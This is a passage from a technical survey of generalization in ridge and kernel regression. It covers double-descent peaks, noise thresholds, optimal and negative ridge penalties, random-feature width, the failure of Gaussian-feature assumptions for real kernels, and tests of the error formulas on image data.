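For isotropic features and no ridge, Hastie et al. and Canatar et al. plot the same error curve, the former against γ = p/n and the latter against n/N. N, the number of equal eigenvalues in Canatar et al., equals p, so substituting 1/γ for n/N turns one formula into the other.

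The error depends only on the ratio. Adding features raises the ratio and adding samples lowers it, so whenever one of the two increases the error, the other decreases it. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1:

| Samples n | More features | More samples |
|---|---|---|
| Above p | Raise the error | Lower it |
| Between 0.55p and p | Lower it | Raise it |
| Below 0.55p | Raise it | Lower it |

With 100 samples and 200 features, for example, the excess risk is 3.5. Another 80 samples would raise it to 9.5. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, adding samples increases the risk until n = p.

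The peak comes entirely from the variance. Below n = p, the ratio df₂/n equals n/p, and the average fit misses a fraction 1 − n/p of every coefficient. The total error is therefore

(r²(1 − n/p)² + σ²) / (1 − n/p).

The denominator vanishes at n = p, but the signal term in the numerator vanishes faster. Without noise, the excess risk is r²(1 − n/p), which falls linearly to zero as n rises to p and has no peak. The noise term in the numerator does not shrink, so dividing it by the vanishing denominator makes its contribution to the risk grow without limit.

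### How much noise it takes

Canatar and colleagues work out when a ridge is too weak to prevent the error from rising with more data. They scale the target's total power to 1 and hold nλ fixed as n grows. For nλ of at least 1, the error rises somewhere along the learning curve if

σ² > 2nλ + 1.

This threshold comes from the first few samples. While n is much smaller than N, the excess risk is about

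1 + (n/N) · (σ² − 1 − 2nλ)/(1 + nλ)².

Above the threshold, even the first samples make the predictions worse than always predicting zero. When nλ is below 1, less noise is enough:

| nλ | Noise variance above which the error rises somewhere |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |

If σ² lies between the value in the table and 2nλ + 1, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The published formula for the lower threshold contains an arctangent that must be taken between 0 and π. With the usual range of −π/2 to π/2, the formula gives a threshold of 0.017 instead of 0.077 at nλ = 0.01.

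For a peak to appear, the noise variance σ² must be at least twice nλ, and about nine times nλ when nλ is very small. The best ridge in this model is nλ = σ² at every sample size, so a regression tuned this way never has a peak.

### Several peaks

On a high-dimensional sphere, each learning stage behaves like the model with equal eigenvalues, so the same condition applies with two substitutions. The ridge becomes the sum of nλ and all higher-degree eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the current degree's eigenvalues. The noise becomes the sum of σ² and the target's power in all higher degrees, divided by its power in the current degree. The error can peak at most once in each stage.

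Suppose that the eigenvalues of degree K add up to K^(−s) and that there is no explicit ridge. Then the built-in ridge and the noise needed for a peak are as follows:

| Degree | Ridge, s = 2 | Noise needed, s = 2 | Ridge, s = 4 | Noise needed, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 4.2 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 2.1 |

Peaks are more likely when the spectrum is steep, and less likely in later stages than in early ones. Canatar and colleagues also computed the spectra of neural tangent kernels and found that they fall more slowly for deeper networks. Depth therefore strengthens the built-in ridge in the early stages.

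Inputs on a sphere have the same variance in every direction. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) replace the sphere with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, where the variance in the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−q). The kernel is a polynomial in xᵀx′. They prove that the common error formula is accurate in this setting, and the results depend on whether q is below or above 1.

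For q below 1, the variance still peaks near n = d, d², d³ and so on, but the peaks shrink as q grows. In their equations, for example, noise adds 1.78σ² to the error for q = 0, 1.54σ² for q = 0.5 and 0.69σ² for q = 0.9 when n = d and the eigenvalues of the higher degrees sum to 5% of the linear part's total.

If the target depends mostly on the high-variance directions, the kernel learns its degree-m part from about d^(m(1−q)) samples instead of d^m. With d = 1,000 and q = 0.5, the quadratic part takes on the order of a thousand samples instead of a million, while the corresponding variance peak stays near a million. This happens because unequal input variances spread out the eigenvalues within each degree. The few directions that contain the target rise above λ_* at small sample sizes, when they add little variance, and the rest do so only at much larger ones. If the target is spread more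 evenly over the directions, the kernel still needs about d^m samples.

For q above 1, the peaks disappear. Under interpolation, the error from fitting noise levels off at a constant multiple of (q − 1)σ², independent of n, much as it does for a power-law kernel spectrum. When nλ is held at a positive constant, the error from fitting noise falls roughly as n^(−(1−1/q)).

### The best ridge for isotropic features

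Hastie et al. find that the best ridge for isotropic features is λ = σ²γ/r², while Canatar et al. find nλ = σ². These are the same result in different units.

In Canatar et al.'s model, the features have variance 1/N and the squared coefficients add up to N. Multiplying the features by √N and dividing the coefficients by √N gives features of variance 1 and r² = 1, as in Hastie et al.'s model. Because the coefficients are smaller, λ has to be N times larger for the penalty λ‖b‖² to have the same effect. The ridge σ²/n therefore becomes σ²N/n, which is σ²γ. For any other r, dividing the responses by r changes the noise variance to σ²/r², so the ridge becomes σ²γ/r².

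For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the best ridge changes the excess risk as follows:

| γ | No ridge | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Tuning the ridge penalty can also change the best number of features. In Hastie et al.'s model with omitted features, at a = 2, the lowest risk for an interpolator is 4.09, at γ ≈ 2.8. With the best ridge penalty, the lowest risk is 3.24, at γ ≈ 1, where an interpolator does worst.

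### When the best ridge is zero or negative

The best ridge penalty can be zero or negative. In the latent-space model, Hastie and colleagues find that λ → 0 is best when γ is large, even if the responses are noisy. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) for finding negative optima in experiments on real data. Kobak and colleagues also proved that a negative ridge can help when one direction has much more variance than the others.

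The effective ridge λ_* explains all of these results. The error depends on the explicit ridge λ only through λ_*, and for any spectrum, target and noise level, some value of λ_* is best. Even when λ = 0, low-variance features raise λ_* above zero. The best λ is positive if they leave λ_* below its best value and negative if they push it above.

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) proves a simple version of this rule. Suppose d informative features of variance 1 are accompanied by a great many pure-noise features that together act like a ridge T. Then the best explicit ridge is

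nλ = dσ²/‖β‖² − T.

The first term is the best ridge for the informative features alone, and T is the part that the noise features already supply.

The earlier example with 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001 can give all three signs. The weak directions have T = 10, and the target has norm 1 and lies in the strong directions. Only the noise variance changes:

| σ² | λ by the simple rule | Best λ by the full formula | Excess risk at λ = 0 | Excess risk at best λ |
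|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.095 | −0.051 | 0.0155 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The simple rule subtracts too much at low noise because it treats the tail as an exact ridge, as if every eigenvalue of the tail's contribution to XXᵀ were 10. These eigenvalues actually range from about 8.1 to 12.1. Subtracting almost 10 would leave some of them close to zero or negative, and the noise along those directions would dominate the fit.

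Tsigler and Bartlett study spectra with a sharp drop followed by a long plateau, and allow for this scatter by setting λ to −T plus a safety margin. The margin then replaces T in their upper bound on the bias. When the plateau is long enough and the noise weak enough, the new upper bound on the error is below their lower bound for λ = 0, which proves that a negative ridge is better in these cases.

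The latent-space result depends on restricting λ to zero or more, as Hastie and colleagues did. For 400 samples, 20 hidden variables, 8,000 features and no noise in the responses, the common formula gives an excess risk of 0.0027 at λ = 0 and about half that, 0.0014, at λ ≈ −8.5. The measurement noise in the features already acts as a ridge of about 20, which is too large, so λ = 0 does best only when negative values are excluded.

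Wu and Xu show that a negative ridge helps only in overparameterised problems. With fewer features than samples, λ_* is zero at λ = 0, so there is no built-in ridge to cancel. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* covers an exception, where the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

Multiplying the whole interpolator by a constant above 1 can also correct too much built-in shrinkage. Freeman (2025) proves in *Shrinkage to Infinity* that this lowers the error for a class of strongly unequal spectra with p much larger than n. In the example with σ² = 0.05, the common formula gives a best multiplier of 1.10 and an excess risk of 0.0072, compared with 0.0100 for the best negative ridge. The multiplier enlarges the fit by the same factor along every sample direction, whereas a negative ridge enlarges it most along the directions with the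 least variation, which contain mainly noise.

### When a power law favours interpolation

The same reasoning applies to gradually decaying spectra, although they have no clear boundary between head and tail. In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) call overfitting obligatory when a model can predict nearly as well as possible only if its training error is far below its test error. They prove that this is the case for a range of power-law spectra and targets. In the common formula, the ratio of training error to test error is (λ/λ_*)², which is zero for an interpolator and approaches 1 under a very strong ridge.

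The formula also shows how much noise is too much. Let the eigenvalues fall as i^(−c) and the target's powers as i^(−a), with a between c and 2c + 1. For large n, no positive ridge improves on interpolation as long as

σ² ≤ B · (a − c)/(c − 1),

where B is the squared error of the average interpolator. For c = 1.5 and a = 2.5, the noise variance may be up to twice B. The condition a > c means that the coefficients β_i shrink along the spectrum, so the target favours high-variance directions. But B falls towards zero as n grows, and σ² does not. With any fixed amount of noise, enough data will therefore make a positive ridge worthwhile.

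### What counts as a parameter

Hastie and colleagues can vary p, but Σ and β change with it in ways that differ between their models, so p alone does not determine whether more features help. In Bartlett and colleagues' theory, p matters only through the effective ranks.

In Canatar et al.'s theory, the number of parameters can't be varied for a given kernel. The kernel fixes the number of coefficients, which is usually infinite, so only n can change. Changing N in their equal-eigenvalue model means switching to another kernel.

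Random-feature regression separates the two quantities. It draws p features g(w₁, x), …, g(w_p, x) with random weights w_j and fits only their coefficients. This is like training only the last layer of a neural network with one hidden layer. As p grows, the fit approaches regression with a fixed kernel, the average of g(w, x)g(w, x′) over w. So p is a true width, because it changes how well the model approximates the kernel but not the kernel.

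### Width and data as two budgets

Song Mei and Andrea Montanari (2019) solved this model for high-dimensional isotropic inputs, with n, p and the input dimension in proportion. Simon and colleagues give a formula for any kernel spectrum. It needs two effective ridges, λ₁ and λ_*:

n(1 − λ/λ₁) = Σ s_i/(s_i + λ_*)

p(1 − λ₁/λ_*) = Σ s_i/(s_i + λ_*).

The first equation accounts for how the samples are used, and the second for how the features are used. Finite data raise the effective ridge from λ to λ₁, and finite width raises it further to λ_*. With infinitely many features, λ₁ equals λ_*, and the first equation becomes the familiar kernel equation. When λ = 0, the learned fractions add up to the smaller of n and p.

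The formula simplifies a great deal at λ = 0. Write M for the sum of s_iβ_i² · λ_*/(s_i + λ_*), the target's power weighted by the missed fractions. For p > n,

excess risk = excess risk of the kernel interpolator + (σ² + M) · n/(p − n).

The extra term is the entire increase in error due to finite width. For any kernel spectrum, its noise part is σ²/(γ − 1), which is the variance Hastie et al. find for isotropic features. For p < n, the excess risk is (σ² + M)/(1 − p/n) − σ².

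The example with ten strong and 10,000 weak directions can serve as the kernel, with each random feature a random mixture of all 10,010 directions. With 100 samples and σ² = 1, the excess risk is:

| Width p | Excess risk without ridge |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.38 |
| 100 | Unbounded |
| 200 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| Infinite | 0.109 |

The error follows a full double descent and is lowest at infinite width. Widening the model cannot bring its error below the kernel's, so if the kernel suits the target poorly, the error stays high at any width.

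Simon and colleagues prove that adding features or samples always lowers the error when the ridge is optimal at each size. In their formula, if λ rises just enough to keep λ_* the same as features or samples are added, the model still learns the same fraction of every direction. The fit becomes less sensitive to the particular features and samples drawn, so the error falls, and retuning the ridge can only lower it further. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* reaches the same conclusion about samples for ordinary ridge regression.

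This is consistent with the isotropic model, in which extra features raised the error even with the best ridge. In that model, each new feature changed the kernel and moved weight onto directions with no additional signal. Adding random features drawn from a fixed kernel does not have this effect.

Simon and colleagues derive their formula by assuming Gaussian universality. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) proved a finite-sample version for features whose quadratic forms stay close to their averages. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends that result to two models trained in sequence, where a teacher learns from noisy labels and a student with its own width and ridge learns only from the teacher's predictions on new inputs.

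For power-law spectra and targets, the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as the data grow, but not if the teacher's width and ridge are already optimal. If the teacher is poorly tuned and variance dominates its error, a suitable width and ridge always give the student a faster rate. If bias dominates, the student's rate can be improved only in some cases. The student can sometimes reach the best possible rate even though the teacher's own error does not fall to zero. Earlier work on linear regression without a ridge found no such improvement in the rate, so the student's gain depends on regularisation as well as on more data.

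## What happens when the assumptions about the features fail?

Simon and colleagues' formula for random features, like most of the results on kernels so far, treats the features as if they were Gaussian. Real kernel features are all functions of the same input, so they depend on one another. This dependence can leave the error unchanged, change it by a constant factor, or make it grow without limit where the formula predicts a finite value. The input dimension and the size of the ridge largely determine which of these happens.

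### Many features of one input

Suppose that the input x is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the kernel is the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/w). In *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart show that its eigenfunctions satisfy

φ″ = (1/w² − 2p(x)/(ws)) · φ,

where p is the density of the inputs and s is the eigenvalue. When the density is constant, the solutions are sines and cosines, which are uncorrelated but not independent, like the waves on a circle.

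Each wave is bounded, but a scaled sum of waves can still have heavy tails. Suppose the angle θ is spread evenly round a circle, and the 100 features √2·cos(kθ) for k = 1 to 100 are added up and divided by 10. The result has mean square 1, just as it would if the features were independent. But all the waves peak together at θ = 0, where the scaled sum reaches about 14. Its average fourth power is about 132, compared with about 3 for 100 independent features of this kind.

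All three analyses rely on such sums staying near their typical size. Bartlett et al. need the eigenvalues of A_k, the tail's part of XXᵀ, to be similar in size. With 100 random inputs between 0 and 1, the typical spacing is 0.01, but the closest pair is on average only 0.0001 apart. The two samples in that pair have almost identical features, which for w = 1 pushes the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix down to about 0.0001 or less. Independent features with the same spectrum would give about n·s_n, or 0.002. The smallest eigenvalue shrinks as 1/n² and the value for independent features as 1/n, so the ratio between them grows with more data.

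The second derivation by Bordelon and colleagues, which adds one sample at a time, works only if the remaining uncertainty φᵀGφ is nearly the same at every new input. For this kernel without a ridge, the uncertainty at distance u into a gap of length L between training inputs is about 2u(L − u)/(Lw), so it is zero at the training inputs and largest midway between them. Over random gaps, its standard deviation is 89% of its mean, however large n is. The resolvent theorem that Hastie and colleagues use relies on the same kind of uniformity, which follows from its independence assumption. The replica calculation fails for a different reason, which is that it assumes the fit's residuals at new inputs are Gaussian. If the target has a jump, they are tiny almost everywhere and large beside it.

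Cheng and colleagues examined how independence between features affects the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For power-law spectra, they bound this eigenvalue from below by P·n·s_n, up to a constant, where P depends on the sample whose tail is shortest compared with the average. If the features are independent, each tail averages over many unrelated quantities, so P stays above a fixed positive constant. If they are dependent, P can shrink to zero, which makes the upper bound on the test error useless. In simulations, the smallest eigenvalue stayed close to its predicted size for independent Gaussian or uniform features, but fell far below it when the features were cosines or sines of one input.

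The smallest eigenvalue can collapse even when no tail is short. When the features are paired sines and cosines, every tail has the same length because cos² + sin² = 1, and P equals 1, but two inputs that are close together still make the eigenvalue collapse. The bound does not account for this because its proof assumes that every weighted sum of features is light-tailed, and sums of cosines are not.

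Cheng and colleagues also interpolated with a Laplace kernel on normally distributed inputs, and the test error stayed bounded even though the smallest eigenvalue collapsed.

### How far off is the formula in one dimension?

For the Laplace kernel with one input, we can calculate the error from fitting noise directly. When the samples are dense, the interpolator is almost a straight line between neighbouring inputs. At a fraction t of the way across a gap, the noise in the prediction is (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise at the two ends. Its mean square is σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages to 2σ²/3 over t. The common formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting, but because the eigenvalues fall as i^(−2), it gives σ², which is 1.5 times the true value.

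A smoother kernel does much worse. The eigenvalues of (1 + |x − x′|/w)·exp(−|x − x′|/w) fall as i^(−4), for which the formula predicts that noise adds 3σ² to the average squared error. This kernel's norm penalises bending, so the interpolator cannot turn sharply. When two inputs lie 0.0001 apart and their labels differ by 1.4, the curve must climb with a slope of about 14,000. If the next gap is 0.01 wide, the curve then overshoots by about 20 there. With σ = 1, the closest pair alone adds roughly 4 to the average squared error at 100 samples and roughly 40 at 1,000. The error from noise therefore grows without limit as the sample size increases, even though the spectrum is a power law. Only the lower bound in the style of Bartlett and colleagues, a fixed multiple of σ², still holds.

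A kernel's smoothness can thus matter in a way the formula does not capture. Smoothness does not explain why the neural tangent kernel did worse than the Laplace kernel on a disk, because the two are similarly smooth on a circle. Cheng and colleagues leave the difference unexplained.

### Laplace kernels in any fixed dimension

Interpolation with the Laplace kernel can remain inconsistent however the kernel width is chosen. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves this without replacing the kernel features by Gaussian ones. The inputs lie in a unit ball of odd dimension d, with a density bounded above and away from zero. The labels are a smooth nonzero function f₀ plus noise of +1 or −1. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk stays above a positive constant for all widths simultaneously, including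 any width chosen after looking at the data.

The proof has two cases, depending on how the kernel's width compares with the typical spacing between samples, n^(−1/d). If the kernel is not much narrower than the spacing, its norm controls the derivatives of the fitted function. The fit differs from f₀ by exactly 1 at every training input and cannot return to f₀ within a distance much shorter than the spacing, so the neighbourhoods where it is wrong fill a fixed share of the ball. If the kernel is much narrower, its norm is close to the root-mean-square size of a function, and minimising it shrinks the fit. The squared size of the fit is then at most two thirds that of f₀, which leaves a squared error of at least 3% of f₀'s squared size.

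The two cases cover every width. Rakhlin and Zhai assume an odd dimension because the kernel norm then has a simple formula that uses only derivatives of whole-number order. They expect the result to hold in even dimensions too.

The result agrees with Canatar et al.'s formula and Bartlett et al.'s expression that the error from noise does not vanish. The constant in the result is not explicit enough to test the value of about σ²/d given by Canatar et al.'s formula.

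### Upper bounds for real kernels

Barzilai and Shamir (2023) observe in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* that common kernels violate the assumptions of all three analyses. For a Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs, the third and higher moments of the eigenfunctions grow without limit as the index increases. The third moments also diverge for spherical harmonics on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. The first eigenfunction is often a constant, so its mean is not zero.

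They replace independence with two weaker requirements. The squared length of a sample's features in the head and in the tail should never be far above its average, and for some results the tail should never be far below it either. Many common kernels meet both. The variance bound then resembles that of Tsigler and Bartlett, with an extra factor:

variance ≤ C · ρ² · σ² · (k/n + n/R_k).

At λ = 0, ρ is essentially the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of A_k. The bias bound also contains ρ³. If the tail acts like a ridge, ρ is a constant and the bound reduces to the earlier one. Pairs of inputs that are close together increase ρ.

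For data on a sphere, the formula predicts benign overfitting when n grows as d^τ and τ is not a whole number. Because ρ stays constant in high dimensions, Barzilai and Shamir can prove this for the actual features of Gaussian, Laplace and neural tangent kernels, so the conclusion from effective ranks still holds here. For τ = 1.5, their variance bound is proportional to σ²/√d, so going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 reduces it tenfold.

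In a fixed dimension, the guarantee is weaker. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+a)), ρ can grow as n^a and the variance bound grows as σ²n^(2a). With Gaussian features, the variance would settle at aσ². For the Laplace kernel on a sphere in 11 dimensions, a is 0.1, so the bound allows the variance to grow fourfold between 1,000 and a million samples, while the Gaussian calculation has it constant at 0.1σ². Barzilai and Shamir call the slow growth in the bound nearly tempered overfitting. The bias still tends to zero if the target's coefficients shrink fast enough.

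A growing upper bound does not show that the error itself grows, so Barzilai and Shamir ran an experiment with the kernel of an infinitely wide three-layer network in which only the last layer learns. They drew inputs from a disk and fitted noise of variance 1. The median variance over 100 trials kept increasing with n. They plotted the median because a few trials had extreme values. Rare near-duplicate inputs would produce such extremes, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

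A ridge penalty removes most of the difficulty. For the same spectra and λ = n^(−(1+b)), with b between −1 and a, the variance is at most of order σ²n^(−(a−b)/(1+a)), which is the rate for Gaussian features. When a = 1 and λ = 1/n, for example, the variance falls at least as fast as 1/√n. In this setting, the rates implied by Canatar and colleagues' formula hold without assuming that the features are independent.

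### When the exact formula holds

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) showed that the error of kernel ridge regression is close to the value given by Canatar et al.'s formula when the eigenfunctions' moments satisfy a certain condition. This result supports the formula's actual values, which bounds up to a constant cannot do.

The condition, called hypercontractivity, limits how large the higher moments of a combination of eigenfunctions can be relative to its mean square. This rules out tall, narrow peaks like the one in the sum of cosines. For a polynomial of degree ℓ on a sphere of any dimension, the average fourth power is at most 9^ℓ times the square of the mean square. In high dimensions, a kernel learns only low degrees from a realistic number of samples, so 9^ℓ stays moderate. On a circle, each degree has only two waves, so n samples reach degree n/2, and the bound becomes too loose to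 be useful.

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending to Product Kernels*, point out that the condition is hard to verify for many common kernels. Even on a sphere, they note, one can verify the assumptions only for targets that have finite power and no additional smoothness. Their own theorem avoids conditions on the eigenfunctions when the target has a finite kernel norm. It says that the excess risk is of the same order as

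σ² · df₂/n + B,

where B is the squared error of the average fit, as before, and λ itself takes the place of λ_*. In return, the ridge must be strong: nλ must tend to infinity, and the sum of s_i/(s_i + λ) must be small compared with n/ln n. The explicit ridge then dominates the built-in one, so the theorem does not cover interpolation. It does cover the Gaussian kernel with Gaussian inputs, whose eigenfunctions have the badly behaved moments that Barzilai and Shamir describe.

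Proofs of the exact formula also need the tail of the kernel matrix to be close to a multiple of the identity, according to *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar, 2025). This is well understood for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or the corners of a hypercube, but less is known about Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. If n grows as the q-th power of the inputs' effective dimension, theorists expect everything above degree q to act as a ridge. Kaushik and colleagues prove this above degree 4q/3, where earlier work needed 2q. For q = 3, their result settles degrees 5 and 6 but leaves degree 4 open. Outside such special cases, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are usually unknown.

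### A jump where data are scarce

The formula can also fail without noise. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart study inputs on a line, with density proportional to |x|^χ near zero. The target is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. When χ is positive, data become sparser near the class boundary, as often seems to happen in images. The kernel is again the Laplace kernel.

Without a ridge, the fit is wrong mainly between the two samples nearest the boundary, where it runs from −1 to +1 in nearly a straight line. This gap contains about 1/n of the probability, and the error inside it is of order 1. The total error therefore falls as 1/n for every χ.

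The formula of Canatar and colleagues instead assumes that the fit recovers roughly the first n eigenfunctions. By the differential equation above, these can resolve details near zero as small as n^(−2/(χ+2)). The nearest sample is about n^(−1/(χ+1)) away, which is further when χ is positive. The formula thus credits the fit with detail in a region that contains no data. Ignoring constant factors, the scales at n = 10,000 and the resulting rates are:

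| χ | Distance to nearest sample | Finest detail resolved | True error | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | n^(−1) | n^(−4/3) |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | n^(−1) | n^(−3/2) |

For χ = 1, a hundred times more data reduces the error a hundredfold, but the formula predicts a reduction of about 460 times.

The positions of two random samples determine the error, so it varies between datasets even when n is large, and no deterministic formula can match it in every dataset. A ridge smooths the fit, and when it does so over a distance larger than the gap between the two samples, many samples contribute to the prediction at the boundary. The replica prediction then holds. This happens when nλ is well above n^(−1/(χ+1)), which is about 0.01 for χ = 1 and n = 10,000.

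In d dimensions, Tomasini and colleagues' scaling argument gives a threshold of n^(−1/(d+χ)). The ridgeless exponent becomes correct only as d tends to infinity. The theorems of Hastie et al. and Bartlett et al. do not apply here because the features are dependent. The error that Bartlett et al. attribute to label noise is also zero when the labels have no noise.

### When only the squared error is Gaussian

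Some properties of the features remain non-Gaussian even in high dimension. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study features φ(Wx) from a random network layer, as Hastie and colleagues did, but with many more samples and features. Both numbers grow as the square of the input dimension d, so the model can learn quadratic functions.

When the target depends on a few directions of the input, the Gaussian model gives the correct asymptotic error if the training and test losses are both squared error, but fails if either is not.

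In a simplified case, let g = uᵀx be the input's component along one direction u, and let the target be (g² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The fitted function is approximately a multiple of this target plus Gaussian scatter. A Gaussian substitute has the same means and covariances, which fully determine the squared error. But a classifier's error rate also depends on the distribution's shape. The target is positive for 32% of inputs, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive for 50%.

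Wen and colleagues compared two targets that have identical Gaussian substitutes. One depended on a single direction, and the other was a polynomial with random coefficients over all directions. They trained on 1,250 samples with 50-dimensional inputs, using either the squared loss or the hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers, and measured either squared error or the error rate. The Gaussian predictions matched the results for the random polynomial in all four combinations of training loss and error measure. For the single-direction target, they matched only when training used the squared loss and performance was measured by squared error.

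The correction keeps the few relevant directions as they are and replaces everything else with Gaussian quantities. If the target depends on s directions, this adds s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian features, or one for a single direction. Wen and colleagues prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a broad class of losses. Their proof requires a polynomial activation φ and a positive ridge, so it does not cover exact interpolation.

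Hastie et al., Canatar et al. and Bartlett et al. all train and test with squared error, so this failure does not affect their predictions. It does limit what one can infer from them about classification.

### When the true mean is not linear

In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2022) drops Bartlett et al.'s assumption that the mean of y is linear in the features. In this setting, each sample has k head features with almost any distribution, and very many tail features that are nearly orthogonal between samples.

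For an exact fit, the tail must absorb whatever the head coefficients leave over. Let r_i be what is left over for sample i and t_i the squared length of that sample's tail. If the tails are orthogonal, absorbing r_i adds r_i²/t_i to the squared norm of the solution. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore chooses the head coefficients that minimise

‖b_head‖² + Σ r_i²/t_i.

If every t_i equals T, this is ridge regression with nλ = T, which is the built-in ridge described earlier. If the tails differ in length, samples with shorter tails get more weight. As n grows, the first term becomes negligible, and the head coefficients approach a weighted least-squares solution with weights 1/t_i. This solution can differ from the best linear predictor, which weights all samples equally.

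In Shamir's example, the only head feature x₁ is uniform between −a and a, and y = exp(x₁) with no noise. The tail features are Gaussian, scaled so that t_i is close to exp(x₁). All the features are uncorrelated, and the spectrum is a textbook case of benign overfitting. For a = 1, the best coefficient on x₁ is 1.10. The interpolator weights each example by 1/t_i, which cancels the exponential because y/t_i is close to 1. Its coefficient on x₁ therefore tends to the average of x₁ divided by a positive number, which is zero. Its excess risk tends to 0.41 instead of zero, and its total squared error tends to 1.81, the same as predicting zero everywhere. The best linear predictor has a total squared error of 1.41.

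This does not contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which assumes that the mean of y is exactly xᵀβ. Under that assumption, weighted least squares recovers β whatever the weights, because the same line fits best under all of them. The example also violates their independence assumption, since the length of the tail depends on x₁. If the tail were independent of x₁ and all tails had nearly the same length, the weights would be equal and the interpolator's coefficient would be 1.10 despite the curved target. In Shamir's setting, the damage requires both a nonlinear mean and unequal tails that are related to the head. Shamir argues that real data rarely have an exactly linear mean, so the spectrum alone is not enough reason to expect benign overfitting.

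Shamir extends the argument to other losses. An exact fit minimises the training error under both squared and absolute loss, but the best predictions differ. If the noise is −1 with probability 0.8 and +4 with probability 0.2, the best constant prediction is 0 for squared error and −1 for absolute error. The same interpolator cannot approach both, so in such a problem, if overfitting is benign under squared loss, it is not benign under absolute loss. Benign overfitting is again easier to achieve in classification, and he proves it for several classification problems with wrong labels.

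For kernels, the tail lengths determine whether Canatar et al. can treat as noise the part of a target that the kernel cannot express. On a sphere, a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs gives every input the same tail length, so all inputs have equal weight in the fit and the treatment remains valid in high dimensions. The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network without bias terms is proportional to ‖x‖·‖x′‖, so if the inputs differ in length, the shorter ones have shorter tails and more weight in the fit.

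## How well do the formulas predict error on real data and in trained networks?

On image data, the common error formula closely predicts the measured error of kernel regression, even though features computed from images are not independent. The formula requires the kernel's spectrum and the target's coefficients, which are not known exactly for real images. The tests differ mainly in how they obtain them.

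### Tests with every label known

Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first experiment, they used the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network to tell zeros from ones and eights from nines. Each class had its own target function, equal to 1 for images of that class and 0 for others, and they summed the error over the classes. In both tasks, the predicted learning curves matched the average error over 50 random training sets.

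The second experiment used a Gaussian kernel and a very small ridge, nλ = 0.01. The predictions again matched the measured averages on both datasets. With noise of variance 0.5 added to the labels, the error rose to a peak and fell again as n grew, as the formula predicts. Separate measurements of the bias and variance showed that the variance alone caused the peak. The errors from individual training sets scattered widely around the average when n was small, and less as n grew.

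To get the spectrum, they treated the whole dataset of M images, training and test together, as the entire population. The eigenvalues s_i are then those of the M × M kernel matrix divided by M. The average of φ_i(x)·y over all M images is √s_i · β_i, and its square is the power of component i.

This calculation uses the labels of the test images. The experiment therefore checks whether the formula predicts the right error when the spectrum, target and noise level are known. Someone with only n labelled images could not have made this prediction.

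Computing the spectrum from the training set instead of the whole dataset does not work. A kernel matrix of n images has n eigenvalues, and without a ridge the learned fractions must add up to n, so every fraction equals 1. The formula then predicts zero error for clean labels. A larger matrix only delays the problem until the training set is larger. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, computed the spectrum from 25,000 images and found that the predictions got worse as the number of training samples approached 25,000.

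### From image statistics to a learning curve

Karkada and colleagues avoid the large kernel matrix by predicting the spectrum from the covariance matrix of the images. Their method applies to rotation-invariant kernels, such as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. It has four steps:

1. Find the principal components of the images and their variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and rescale each component to variance 1. Call the results z₁, z₂ and so on.
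2. For inputs of typical length, write the kernel as a power series, the sum of c_ℓ(xᵀx′)^ℓ/ℓ! over ℓ.
3. Take products of Hermite polynomials in the z_j as the eigenfunctions. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, and they are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is c_ℓ multiplied by v_j once for each power of z_j.
4. Estimate the target's coefficients from labelled images, and put everything into the common error formula.

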